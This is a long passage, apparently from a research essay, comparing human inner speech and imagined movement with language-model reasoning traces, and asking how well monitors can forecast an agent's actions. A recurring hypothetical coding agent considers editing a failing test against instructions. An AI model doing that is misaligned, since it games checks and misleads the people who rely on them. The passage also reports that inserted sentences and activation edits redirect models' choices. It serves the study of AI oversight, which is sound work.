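Later work suggests that models also use other clues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave models prefilled answers that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these as not its own, without wrongly flagging any of its own answers. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer,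 which they often did without mentioning that anything was wrong. This test used no injected patterns, so it extends the original question to new models but doesn't replicate the evidence about the mechanism.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used injection, but not prefilled words. The researchers added concepts to the activations of an open Qwen model as it processed earlier text, then asked whether it detected anything. It almost always said no, even though its middle layers showed signs of detection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. With nine possible concepts, its answers carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one had been injected.

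Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to covert rehearsal. The researchers asked models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and the models' activations represented aquariums as they wrote. When the researchers told the models not to think about aquariums, the representation was weaker but still above its usual level. As with the imagined press, finding the concept inside the model did not mean that it would appear in the output.

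The analogy with efference copies is limited because the two systems predict different things. The brain uses an efference copy to predict the sensations that a motor command would cause. A model judging a prefilled word seems to use the probability that it would have written that word, which is much closer to what someone forecasting the model's behavior needs. The software samples the next token from a probability distribution that gives the exact chance that the model will write each token.

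A model's next-token probabilities give the chance of each possible next token, but they do not directly give the chance of an action that may come hundreds of tokens later. When the agent with the failing test writes that it could change the expected value, its probabilities apply to the next token of that sentence. The edit would require a later tool call, and much of what the agent will write before then is undecided. A model's activations can contain information about later choices, since classifiers have used them to predict an answer before any reasoning appears, but researchers have to measure how accurate such predictions are.

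## How inner speech and imagined movement differ from speaking and moving

The brain seems to process a rehearsed act partly as it would a real one, but a rehearsal can help someone predict only the parts of the act that it includes. Anyone predicting an act from its rehearsal therefore needs to know what people leave out when they speak or move only in their heads.

One plausible rule is that rehearsal keeps what the brain plans in advance and loses what performing the act adds, such as random variation, slips and sensory feedback. Speech is a good test of this rule, because people also make slips in inner speech.

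### Tongue-twisters in silence

People who silently say "thirty-seven silver thistles" often notice a slip such as "thilver" (Dell and Oppenheim, 2012, *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech*). Spoken slips follow two familiar patterns, and researchers can check whether silent slips do too.

The first pattern is lexical bias, the tendency of slips to form real words. "Reef leech" becomes "leaf reach" more readily than "wreath league" becomes "leath reeg". The second is the phonemic similarity effect, the tendency of similar sounds to replace each other. Speakers make r and l in the same part of the mouth, but b with the lips, so "reef" slips to "leaf" more often than to "beef".

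Lexical bias requires the brain to use its knowledge of words, whereas the similarity effect requires finer detail about sounds, called features, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes a consonant. If inner speech is ordinary speech with the mouth held still, silent slips should show both patterns as strongly as spoken slips do. If inner speech lacks the finer detail, lexical bias should remain but the similarity effect should weaken.

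Oppenheim and Dell (2008), in *Inner speech slips exhibit lexical bias, but not the phonemic similarity effect*, tested this with 48 people and four-word sequences such as "lean reed reef leech". The first and last words begin with l and the middle two with r, which makes people prone to saying "leaf" for "reef". In a matching sequence, "bean reed reef beech", the competing sound is b, which is less similar to r. Replacing "reef" with "wreath" in either sequence makes the same slip produce a non-word.

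Participants first learned each sequence by reciting it aloud four times to a slow metronome. They then recited it four more times at double the speed, either aloud or silently, depending on whether they saw a picture of a mouth or a head. As soon as they noticed a slip, they stopped and reported it and what they had meant to say.

Slips produced words more often than non-words, both aloud (48 to 21) and in silence (36 to 20). Similar sounds replaced each other more often than dissimilar sounds did aloud (66 to 36), but not in silence (39 to 52). Oppenheim and Dell concluded that inner speech keeps words and individual speech sounds but has less detail about the features of those sounds. They got the same pattern from a computer model of speech production by blocking its access to features.

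### How much detail inner speech keeps

Another possible explanation was that people fail to notice slips between similar sounds when they can't hear themselves. Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011), in *Error biases in inner and overt speech*, ran three experiments with 112 people and 18,432 recitations. In the first two, participants performed half of the tongue-twisters with loud noise in their headphones. If hearing oneself mattered, the noise should have weakened the similarity effect in speech aloud, but it didn't.

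More surprisingly, silent slips also showed the similarity effect, even in the third experiment, which used almost the same tongue-twisters as the original study. The table gives the number of slips in each condition.

| Experiment | Aloud: similar / dissimilar | Ratio | Silent: similar / dissimilar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheim and Dell | 66 / 36 | 1.8 | 39 / 52 | 0.8 |
| Corley and colleagues, first | 34 / 12 | 2.8 | 28 / 16 | 1.8 |
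| Corley and colleagues, second | 53 / 21 | 2.5 | 50 / 29 | 1.7 |
| Corley and colleagues, third | 43 / 14 | 3.1 | 27 / 13 | 2.1 |

Across their three experiments, Corley and colleagues estimated that people were 2.3 times as likely to report a slip between similar sounds as one between dissimilar sounds. The difference between silent and spoken recitation was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They concluded that people plan inner speech down to the features of individual sounds, even when they do not intend to speak.

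Oppenheim (2012), in *The Case for Subphonemic Attenuation in Inner Speech*, replied that an effect can be present in both conditions but differ in size. In every row of the table, the ratio is lower for silent speech. Oppenheim combined Corley and colleagues' data with data from two experiments by Oppenheim and Dell, for a total of 912 slips. Silent slips showed a similarity effect, contrary to the 2008 result, but the effect was about 1.6 times as large in speech with mouth movements. This gap was about the same size in both laboratories' data, but it was harder to detect in Corley and colleagues' data because their participants made the relevant slips less than half as often as Oppenheim and Dell's.

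Inner speech keeps some of the fine detail of speech aloud, though typically less of it. Oppenheim was defending an earlier claim, but the reanalysis is convincing because it includes the critics' own data and the difference is in the same direction in all five experiments.

Inner speech also varies in how detailed it is. Dell and Oppenheim describe a second experiment, from 2010, in which people mouthed the tongue-twisters without making a sound. Mouthing restored the similarity effect, so silence alone could not have caused its loss. Dell and Oppenheim suggest that people make their inner speech as detailed as its purpose requires. Someone remembering a shopping list needs only the words, while an actress rehearsing a speech also cares how it will sound.

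Oppenheim and Dell (2008) noted that inner speech may be more detailed when a person is about to say the words aloud. If so, the level of detail in someone's inner speech might help predict whether they will speak. Their experiment could not test this, because participants had already learned from a picture whether to recite aloud.

### Slips that survive without speech

People make slips in tongue-twisters even when they recite them silently, which contradicts one part of the proposed rule. Across the three experiments by Corley and colleagues, participants reported about two thirds as many errors of all kinds when reciting silently (960) as when reciting aloud (1,427). This suggests that many slips arise during planning.

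People may well leave many errors out when they report on their inner speech. In the third experiment, participants reported 361 errors in their speech aloud, but a listener who checked the recordings found 826. Inner speech cannot be recorded, so nobody can check reports of it in this way.

People may also correct their inner speech before they notice a mistake in it. In Corley and colleagues' second experiment, half of the items were made-up words, and lexical bias, the tendency for slips to form real words, disappeared whether people spoke silently or aloud. The researchers suggest that people usually filter out non-words while planning speech, but stop doing so when a task contains many of them. If so, silent rehearsal includes some of the checking that precedes speech, as well as the plan.

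### Inner speech in the motor cortex

Researchers learn about slips in inner speech only from what people report. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded inner speech more directly, through electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. They wanted to help people with paralysis communicate without the effort of trying to speak. According to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*, three of the four participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and the fourth had had a brain stem stroke.

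Researchers have decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying. One of their main findings, as reported in *A brain-computer interface that reads inner thoughts* (Bownds, 2025), is that attempted, inner and heard speech share a representation in the motor cortex. Brain scans don't typically show inner speech activating the primary motor cortex, but electrodes implanted in the brain may pick up signals that scans miss.

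If hearing a word produces a similar pattern in a person's motor cortex to trying to say it, that pattern alone isn't enough to predict that they are about to say the word. They might only be thinking it or hearing someone else say it.

The motor cortex responds less strongly to imagined speech than to attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues also identified a "motor-intent" dimension, a pattern of activity that distinguishes the two even when the words are the same. A decoder could therefore use one part of the signal to identify what a person is saying inwardly and another to detect whether they are trying to speak.

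A speech device needs both kinds of information. While participants were counting, Kunz and colleagues could decode some of their private inner speech, which users might not want a computer to say aloud. They also developed reliable ways to prevent this. However, they studied only four people and compared imagined speech with speech attempted using impaired muscles. The difference between inner and overt speech could be larger in people who can speak, because they also hear and feel themselves talking.

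### Functional equivalence and the time movements take

The claim that rehearsing a movement matches performing it goes back largely to the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod. Hurst and Boe draw on his work to divide a movement into four stages. To pick up a mug, you choose that goal, then plan to reach out and wrap your fingers around the handle. Your brain translates the plan into signals for particular muscles and finally sends them. According to functional equivalence, only the last stage differs when you imagine the movement. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jeannerod as saying that imagined movements "are in fact actions, except for the fact that they are not ...".

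If that is right, imagining a movement should take about as long as making it. Dahm and Rieger (2015), in *Cognitive constraints on motor imagery*, list studies that found similar durations for imagined and actual walking, rowing, speed skating, writing and reaching. People who take longer to walk a route or type a text also tend to take longer to imagine doing so.

Imagined movements also follow Fitts's law, which describes how people slow down for harder targets. Roberts, Wood and Wakefield (2020), in *Examining the equivalence between imagery and execution within the spatial domain*, give the formula:

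MT = a + b × log₂(2A / W)

MT is the movement time, A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. For a target 4 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away, the index is log₂(8) = 3. Halving the width raises the index to 4, so if b is 100 milliseconds, the movement takes 100 milliseconds longer.

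Roberts and colleagues note that people tend to imagine movements somewhat more slowly than they make them (a is larger), but a harder target usually adds about the same amount of time in both cases (b is similar). A person who is only imagining can't miss the target, so the extra time for harder targets suggests that the brain takes difficulty into account when it plans.

But people also know from experience that small targets take longer to hit, so they could simply wait for a suitable length of time instead of imagining the movement. Matching durations can't rule this out. In *Neural correlates of motor imagery and execution in real-world dynamic behavior* (Mustile, Kourtis and colleagues, 2024), people walked six steps, imagined walking them or counted silently to six. Walking typically took about 3.5 seconds, imagining 3.9 and counting 3.8. Imagined walking was at least as close in duration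 to counting as it was to walking.

Electrodes on the scalp showed that the beta rhythm, electrical activity at 13 to 35 cycles per second, weakened early in both real and imagined walking, and more than it did in counting. This rhythm typically weakens over motor areas when people prepare and make a movement. It grew stronger again at the end of both real and imagined walking. The participants had practised by walking just before they imagined it, so the match may be closer than it would be without practice.

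An experiment by Dahm and Rieger gives better evidence of shared planning. On each trial, 23 people saw two symbols, one for each hand, that showed which buttons to reach for. Depending on the rules, two identical symbols could mean mirrored or parallel movements. People were slower when the symbols differed, whether they made the movements or only imagined them. Having to work out what the symbols meant would explain a slower start in both cases, but the imagined movement itself also took longer. Few people are likely to have expectations about how mismatched symbols affect their arms.

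### Counting backwards while moving

Functional equivalence also predicts that anything that slows a real movement will slow an imagined one by a similar amount. Glover, Bibby and Tuomi (2020), in *Executive functions in motor imagery*, tested this by distracting people with mental arithmetic. One group picked up a small disc with the right hand and put it into a narrow cylinder, while another group only imagined doing so. Both groups pressed a key with the left hand at the start and end of the movement, and on half of the trials they also counted backwards by threes.

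Counting slowed the real movement by 324 milliseconds and the imagined one by 2,217 milliseconds. Imagined movements were slower to begin with, but that doesn't explain the difference, because counting also slowed them by a larger percentage. On trials with an extra key press in the middle, the real movement went from about 1.7 to 2.1 seconds (23% longer) and the imagined one from about 3.3 to 6.3 seconds (93% longer).

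In a second experiment, repeating a number slowed the imagined movement by 883 milliseconds and the real one by 97. In a third, thinking of words that began with a given letter added about one and a half seconds to the imagined movement and less than half a second to the real one.

Glover and colleagues explain the results with the motor-cognitive model, the rival theory that imagined and real movements share only their planning. During a real movement, sight and touch help guide the hand with little attention. People who imagine the movement have to construct each stage deliberately and keep track of where they are, which uses the same mental resources as counting.

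Some participants may have paused the imagined movement while they worked out the next number, and Glover and colleagues accept that switching between tasks was part of the cause. But imagining still competed with counting in a way that moving did not, which is hard to reconcile with strict functional equivalence between imagining and moving. A weaker version, in which only the planning is the same, remains possible.

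Researchers can time an imagined movement only if participants somehow mark its progress, and the marking itself can slow the imagined movement down. In this experiment, the extra key press, which marked the moment of grasping the disc, added 1,548 milliseconds to the imagined movement and 7 to the real one. Similarly, Dahm and Rieger found that imagining took longer than moving only when participants had to signal both the start and the end.

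### Where an imagined hand lands

Muscles don't carry out commands perfectly, and fast, forceful movements vary more than slow ones. So when people aim at the same point many times, their hands land in a wider area if they hurry. Roberts and colleagues measured the width of that area as 4.133 times the standard deviation of the landing points, which covers about 95% of them.

In one experiment, 17 people were asked to move a pen 24 centimetres to a cross on a tablet in 400, 600 or 800 milliseconds. For the imagined version, participants lifted the pen, imagined the movement and put the pen back down near the starting point when their imagined hand arrived. They then moved a cursor to where they thought the imagined hand had landed.

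When people really moved, the landing area widened by roughly 6 millimetres as the time fell from 800 to 400 milliseconds. Neither measure of the imagined movements showed a significant change. Roberts and colleagues conclude that imagery reflects the planned parts of a movement but not the random variation that performing it adds.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The pen's own landing point is weak evidence because putting a pen back where it started takes much the same small movement however far and fast the imagined hand travels. The cursor estimates are more relevant but very uncertain. Given the reported average and its standard error, the imagined landing area could have widened by as much as 9 millimetres or narrowed by about 2, a range that includes the widening found in real movements.

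Participants imagined missing the target, with estimates off by about 4.4 millimetres, compared with 2.5 for real movements. Some of this error could come from remembering the imagined position and moving the cursor to it. Or people may expect their aim to vary and so imagine some errors, but not more of them at higher speeds.

### Shared brain areas

Van Caenegem and colleagues compared imagined movement, real movement and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. They combined 697 brain-imaging papers, most of them on working memory, to find where reported activity clustered across experiments. Working memory activated 60% of the brain volume that imagined movement activated, while real movement activated only 28% of it.

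These percentages depend heavily on the size of each network, so they support the motor-cognitive model less strongly than they seem to. The working-memory network was about two and a half times as large as the one for real movement, which made it more likely to overlap with any other network. The network for real movement was smaller than the one for imagery and could not have covered more than 69% of it. When Van Caenegem and colleagues adjusted the networks to similar sizes, the overlap was 36% for working memory and 32% for real movement.

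The adjusted figures support only a slight preference for working memory. But they are evidence against the idea that imagining a movement is the same as moving without the last step, because most of the imagery network lies outside the network for real movement. Mustile and colleagues likewise found that beta activity was more widespread during imagined walking than during real walking.

Two tasks can also activate the same brain area but produce different activity in its cells. Van Caenegem and colleagues describe a study that recorded from the primary motor cortex as people imagined or made wrist movements. The researchers separated the activity into a part common to both, a part specific to real movement and a part specific to imagery. The imagery part followed the dynamics of a real movement but sent no commands to the muscles. As with attempted and inner speech, activity in the motor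 cortex reflected both the content of the movement and whether the person was really moving.

### What planning leaves out

Given these results, the rule that rehearsal includes the plan but not what performance adds needs two corrections. Many slips also occur in inner speech, so they don't all come from performance. Rehearsal also has its own demands, such as the attention needed to imagine a movement without seeing or feeling it.

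The corrected rule helps explain why people sometimes exaggerate difficulties when they imagine them. *Is there symmetry in motor imagery?* (Dahm and Rieger, 2016) reports that carrying a weight slows imagined walking more than real walking. People carrying a real load push harder to compensate, and they may neglect this extra force when they imagine the walk. People also exaggerate how much slower their non-dominant hand is than their dominant one. Glover and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a slippery egg slowed people more when they imagined lifting it than when they actually lifted it. In each case, people seem to plan for the difficulty without fully anticipating how their bodies will cope.

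Rehearsal lacks real feedback, which comes only once the act begins. Someone reaching for a cup can use that feedback to correct the movement halfway. Similarly, when the coding agent with the failing test considers a command in its reasoning trace, it can guess what the command will return, but it sees the real result only after the software has run it. An unexpected error message may change what the agent does next, so a reader can't tell from a trace written before the command how the agent will respond to that message, though the trace may contain a plan for one.

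How well an imagined movement matches the real one also often depends on practice with the real movement, which is why Roberts and colleagues had their participants practise it first. Fast typists tend to imagine typing fast, but people who imagine typing in a style they don't normally use fail to reproduce the constraints of really typing that way. The time a practised typist takes to imagine typing a sentence is therefore a reasonable guide to how long typing it would take, but the same person's first attempt to imagine typing with two fingers is a poor guide.

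## What separates a considered action from an executed one

People plan much of a movement when they imagine it but keep still. If the brain also prepares commands for the muscles, something must stop those commands from taking effect. An AI agent has no muscles, so something else must separate the actions it considers from the ones it takes.

### Three accounts of keeping still

Hurst and Boe list three ways in which the brain could prevent an imagined movement from becoming a real one. The command to the muscles may be too weak to set them off. It may be strong enough, but other nerve cells block it. Or the brain may raise the threshold that a command has to reach. (If imagery shares only the planning of a movement, as the motor-cognitive model holds, the brain never produces a muscle command and has nothing to stop.)

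As a simplification, suppose the muscles contract only if

u − i > θ

where u is the strength of the command, i is the inhibition and θ is the threshold. Weak activation means a low u, active inhibition a high i, and a raised threshold a high θ. The condition can also be written u > θ + i, so inhibition and a raised threshold have the same effect on whether someone moves. This makes them hard to tell apart from behavior.

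Muscle recordings don't show which of the three accounts is right either. *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands* (Guillot, Di Rienzo and colleagues, 2012) lists 22 studies that found no muscle activity during imagery and 19 that found some. When there is activity, it can be specific to the imagined action. For instance, people who imagined lifting a 9-kilogram dumbbell showed more of it than people who imagined lifting half that weight. Part of the motor command seems to reach the muscles, which could happen under any of the three accounts.

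Guillot and colleagues also describe a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who unknowingly made the hand movements they were trying to imagine. This suggests that imagining a movement normally requires inhibiting it, and that the damage had removed this inhibition, though the evidence comes from only one patient.

Rieger, Dahm and Koch (2016) looked for traces of inhibition in the next movement in *Inhibition in motor imagery*. On each trial, 23 students either reached for a button or imagined doing so. Real and imagined movements affected the next trial differently, which would not be expected if imagining were just a weaker form of moving. When one real movement followed another, people started sooner if they used the same hand again, but after an imagined movement, they started later with the same hand. Imagined movements also took about 50 milliseconds longer after another imagined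 movement than after a real one.

These results suggest that people inhibit movement in general during imagery, and movement of the imagined hand in particular. This is evidence against weak activation being the whole explanation. But Rieger and colleagues assumed that inhibition has after-effects because it raises thresholds, so their experiment can't distinguish between the other two accounts.

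Research on monkeys suggests another possibility, that motor areas may prepare a movement using patterns of activity that cancel out before they reach the muscles. For example, if a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' activity, one cell can become more active and the other less without moving the muscle. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) argues that this hypothesis appears to conflict with some earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) reports evidence against it from an area that controls eye movements. The hypothesis is about preparing real movements, but something similar could explain how the motor cortex distinguishes attempted speech from inner speech.

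### How late a person can cancel

Before a voluntary movement, a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential builds up over motor areas of the brain, and it can start more than a second ahead. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can still change their minds once this buildup has begun, in an experiment that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes as a duel with a computer.

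Ten participants won a point if they pressed a floor button with their foot while a light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times, and participants won about two thirds of the trials. The researchers then trained a classifier to detect an upcoming movement from brain recordings and turn the light red when it did. After that, participants won only about a third.

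People could still cancel many of the movements the classifier had predicted. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active, they rarely moved. If it turned red later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, but sometimes stopped before they reached the button.

A trial without movement could have been a false alarm by the classifier. To check, the researchers left the light unchanged on 40% of trials while the classifier made its predictions. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement. The classifier could therefore detect movements that early, which suggests that people had cancelled at least some movements when the light turned red. A second brain signal of preparation, which the classifier's predictions did not depend on, also appeared in the trials without movement.

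The exact point of no return is uncertain and probably varies from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* cites another estimate of about 130 milliseconds before the action. People can sometimes cancel an action very late. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, ten people had to stop themselves from pressing a key when they received a signal. In 53% of the trials in which they succeeded, their finger muscles had already begun to respond.

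### What turns text into an action

An agent's reasoning is already output, so no mechanism has to suppress it. It has no outside effect because the agent's software, as in Codex, runs only text formatted as a tool call.

Reasoning and action can differ only in where the same text appears in an agent's output. In the grid world of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agent moves by ending its output with a short line of code that names a direction. If that line appears earlier, inside the reasoning trace, the agent stays where it is.

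A tool call has a kind of point of no return. The model can still write something else until it finishes writing the call. The software then runs the call, unless a monitor or a person who has to approve it blocks it. But an unfinished tool call has no effect, whereas a person who cancels a movement late may already have started to move.

To forecast what an agent will do, we therefore need to know what it will write when it reaches the call and how early in the trace that is determined.

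### Finding the commitment point

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures this by interrupting the model. The researchers cut a trace off partway, add a fixed phrase that forces an immediate answer, and record the probability of each possible action. Write âₖ for the most probable action at the k-th cut. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the preferred action never changes again:

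k* = min { k : âⱼ = âₖ for all j ≥ k }

If the preferred actions at six successive cuts are left, up, left, up, up and up, the commitment point is the fourth cut. Every trace has a commitment point, because the last cut always qualifies, but we can identify it only after the trace ends. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again before the end.

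The agent in this study was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step it saw the whole grid, but none of its earlier moves, and chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers studied 1,276 of these decisions and cut each reasoning trace at up to 80 points.

Over the first tenth of the trace, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the action it eventually took, barely above the 0.34 it assigned before any reasoning. Over the final quarter, the average was 0.92. The preferred action changed six times on average before commitment, and the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace.

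The model usually announced its decision long after its preference had settled, if at all. For 753 decisions, the researchers found a concluding sentence that named the final action, with no mention of a different action after it. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens. The researchers found no such sentence for the other two fifths of decisions.

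Only 37% of decisions reached the commitment point before the trace first mentioned a direction as a possible move, so the model usually hadn't committed before it began writing about its options. The researchers note that the probability of the eventual action rose just as much when they counted only the text before that first mention. However, the late cuts in that comparison all come from traces that took a long time to name a direction, and these traces may not be typical.

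Much of what looks like problem-solving in the traces came after commitment, when the preferred move had stopped changing. According to the same model's labels, the share of sentences that worked towards a solution rose from 25% before commitment to 45% afterwards, while the share that described the grid fell from 68% to 29%.

### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

The gap in the study's title is between an action and the information available to the model. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate, from the model's activations, how likely it took each state of the game to be. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. Write V(s, a) for the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and E for the average over the states the model might think it is in. The belief-action gap of the action a that the model takes is

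R = maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

In an invented example from the study, the expected value is 2.47 for moving right and 3.95 for moving up, so the gap for an agent that moves right is 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.27 when it reasoned first. But the classifiers identified the agent's exact position in only 13% of cases after reasoning, down from 35% before. Reasoning seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with its information without making that information more precise. These figures are tentative because the inferred values predicted the model's choices poorly, matching its choice among four actions 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after.

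The model's answers to direct questions showed a similar pattern. The researchers asked it at many points in the trace whether it had the key, whether the door was open and where the nearby walls were. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer becoming right or wrong. In three cases examined separately, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

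### A settled choice can still change

The reasoning swap described earlier comes from this study and shows that the trace strongly influences the choice. When the researchers told the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning, its choice changed in only 5.8% of cases.

Even a short insertion could change the model's choice. The researchers added a sentence beginning "Wait, I should double-check this", followed by a claim that the model's second choice was correct. When the eventual action had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the one named in the insertion. When the probability was 0.95 or higher, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no action changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

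In these tests the model had to answer immediately. If it had been free to continue reasoning, it might have looked at the grid again and rejected the false claim, so such a sentence would probably change the action less often in an ordinary run than it did in the tests.

Edits to the model's activations had much less effect. These edits targeted the last dozen or so tokens before the forced answer, where the activations predicted fairly well how decisive the model was. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing them at one layer with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

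A trace can redirect the model even though the choice is often settled halfway through, because commitment describes what happens along the trace the model actually wrote, while causation depends on what would happen with a different trace. Suppose the coding agent with the failing test writes twenty sentences, and from the tenth onwards it would always choose to fix the code if interrupted. The last ten sentences made no difference to its preferred action, but the first ten may have produced that preference. And if the fifteenth had said that the user now allowed changes to the tests, the agent might have edited the test instead. Commitment is therefore much less final than the point after which a person can't avoid starting to move.

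### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

*Reasoning Theater* examines larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. It calls reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't show it. In one trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times. A classifier reading R1's activations was more than 90% confident of the final answer from the start.

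This was common on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. The classifier stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout 215 of R1's 522 traces. The researchers also compared how quickly the classifier and a monitor reading the text improved over the course of a trace, with zero meaning that both improved equally fast. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on harder science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the classifier and the monitor improved at different rates even on the harder questions.

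A written change of mind is some evidence that the model is still undecided. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the classifier's confidence. But the paper's counts for R1 on MMLU support a weaker claim. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred in 2.0% of steps in traces where the classifier was consistently confident, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to come after shifts in confidence, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before them, and the pattern depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

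If the later reasoning adds little, stopping a model early should barely reduce its performance. On MMLU, taking the classifier's answer once it was 95% confident saved 68% of R1's tokens and preserved 97% of its original performance. On the harder questions, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also preserved 97% of performance. The small loss means either the later reasoning sometimes mattered or the classifier sometimes mispredicted R1's final answer.

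### A plan without words

A network can also plan actions without writing anything. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network outputs only moves and isn't a language model.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activations for each square of the board to predict whether the player would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the routes showed the network first planning an obvious path that wouldn't work, then replacing it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network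 wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, which is consistent with the network using the time to improve its plan.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. Each classifier had learned a list of numbers, w, for every label, such as "left" or "never". Adding w to a square's activations g gives

g′ = g + w

and pushes the network towards treating the square as if it had that label. The researchers used levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player then took the long route in 90–99% of cases. In similar levels where a box could go either way, the edit succeeded in 56–81% of cases. Random edits of similar strength succeeded in 4–34%.

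It is not clear why such edits worked so much better in the Sokoban network than in gpt-oss-20b. The Sokoban network's plan is easier to edit because each square has separate activations, and the researchers repeated at least part of the edit at every step. The edits to gpt-oss-20b changed only a dozen or so tokens, and the model could still draw on the rest of its trace. Cox and colleagues shifted activations while their chat models were writing, and often changed both the reasoning and the answer. An edit may therefore need to last long enough to affect the text the model later reads.

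## Hypothetical choices and real ones

In the experiments on imagined movement, the researchers chose the movement and participants imagined carrying it out. Working out what one would do in an imagined situation is different because the choice is still open. A tennis player who imagines a serve has already decided to serve, whereas someone who wonders whether they would return a lost wallet is predicting their own choice.

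Developers can ask an AI agent for the same kind of forecast. In the failing-test example, the developer could ask the agent, before handing over any code, whether it would ever change a test against instructions. If it answers no, the developer needs to know how well such answers predict what agents do.

Let ŷ be what someone says they would do, as an amount or a rate, and y what they do. The bias is the average of ŷ − y. The correlation r between ŷ and y shows whether people with a higher ŷ tend to have a higher y. If everyone gave exactly half of what they said they would, the bias would be large but r would be 1, and a forecaster who knew about the halving could predict every gift.

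### Shocks for money

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, another person was due to receive a painful electric shock, and the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken it. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock. At the end, a random draw would multiply the participant's remaining money by up to ten. Participants had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched each shock on what they took to be live video.

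Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while those who made the choice for real kept £12.52. Everyone in the real version kept some money, but only 7% of the hypothetical group said they would. The researchers had also described the experiment to 88 other people, and 74% expected participants to inflict less harm when the situation was real.

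Part of this gap may come from how the question was asked. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it, so someone inclined to pay 40p each time had no obvious way to say so. The real version let people compromise in every round.

FeldmanHall and colleagues addressed this objection in a second study, which tested three more imaginary versions: a longer description, a computer task with all 20 rounds, and a near-real version in which people also met the other person and felt the sample shock. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed. In the near-real version, where the money and the shocks were still imaginary, the amount they kept did not differ detectably from the amount in the real version. Only 15 people did the near-real version, so a difference of two or three pounds could have gone unnoticed, but most of the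 original gap disappeared even though no real money was involved.

FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people given only a bare description have to imagine the situation themselves, and then fall back on the rule against hurting others. Emotion is another possible explanation. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, which turned a trolley-style dilemma into a real game show, points out that calm people mispredict how they will choose when they are worked up. The near-real version can't separate these explanations, because meeting the other person adds both detail and feeling.

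### Five mice or one

FeldmanHall and colleagues put different people in each version, so their results show a bias but can't show whether one person's answer predicts that person's conduct. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, from 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues examined both. Participants faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful but harmless shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one mouse instead. (The machine was a fake, which participants didn't know.)

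In the real situation, 84% of people pressed the button. In a separate group that only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. The people who faced the mice had also answered written moral dilemmas, and their answers did not predict who would press the button, but did predict some of what people felt and thought about the decision.

Most of the written dilemmas were about killing people rather than shocking mice, so the missing correlation is less surprising than it sounds. The scoring may also be at fault. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises classing every decision to act as utilitarian and every decision not to act as deontological, meaning based on moral rules. If people press a button for several different reasons, a score that treats those reasons as the same would predict poorly even if everyone understood their own reasons.

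### Stated prices and good intentions

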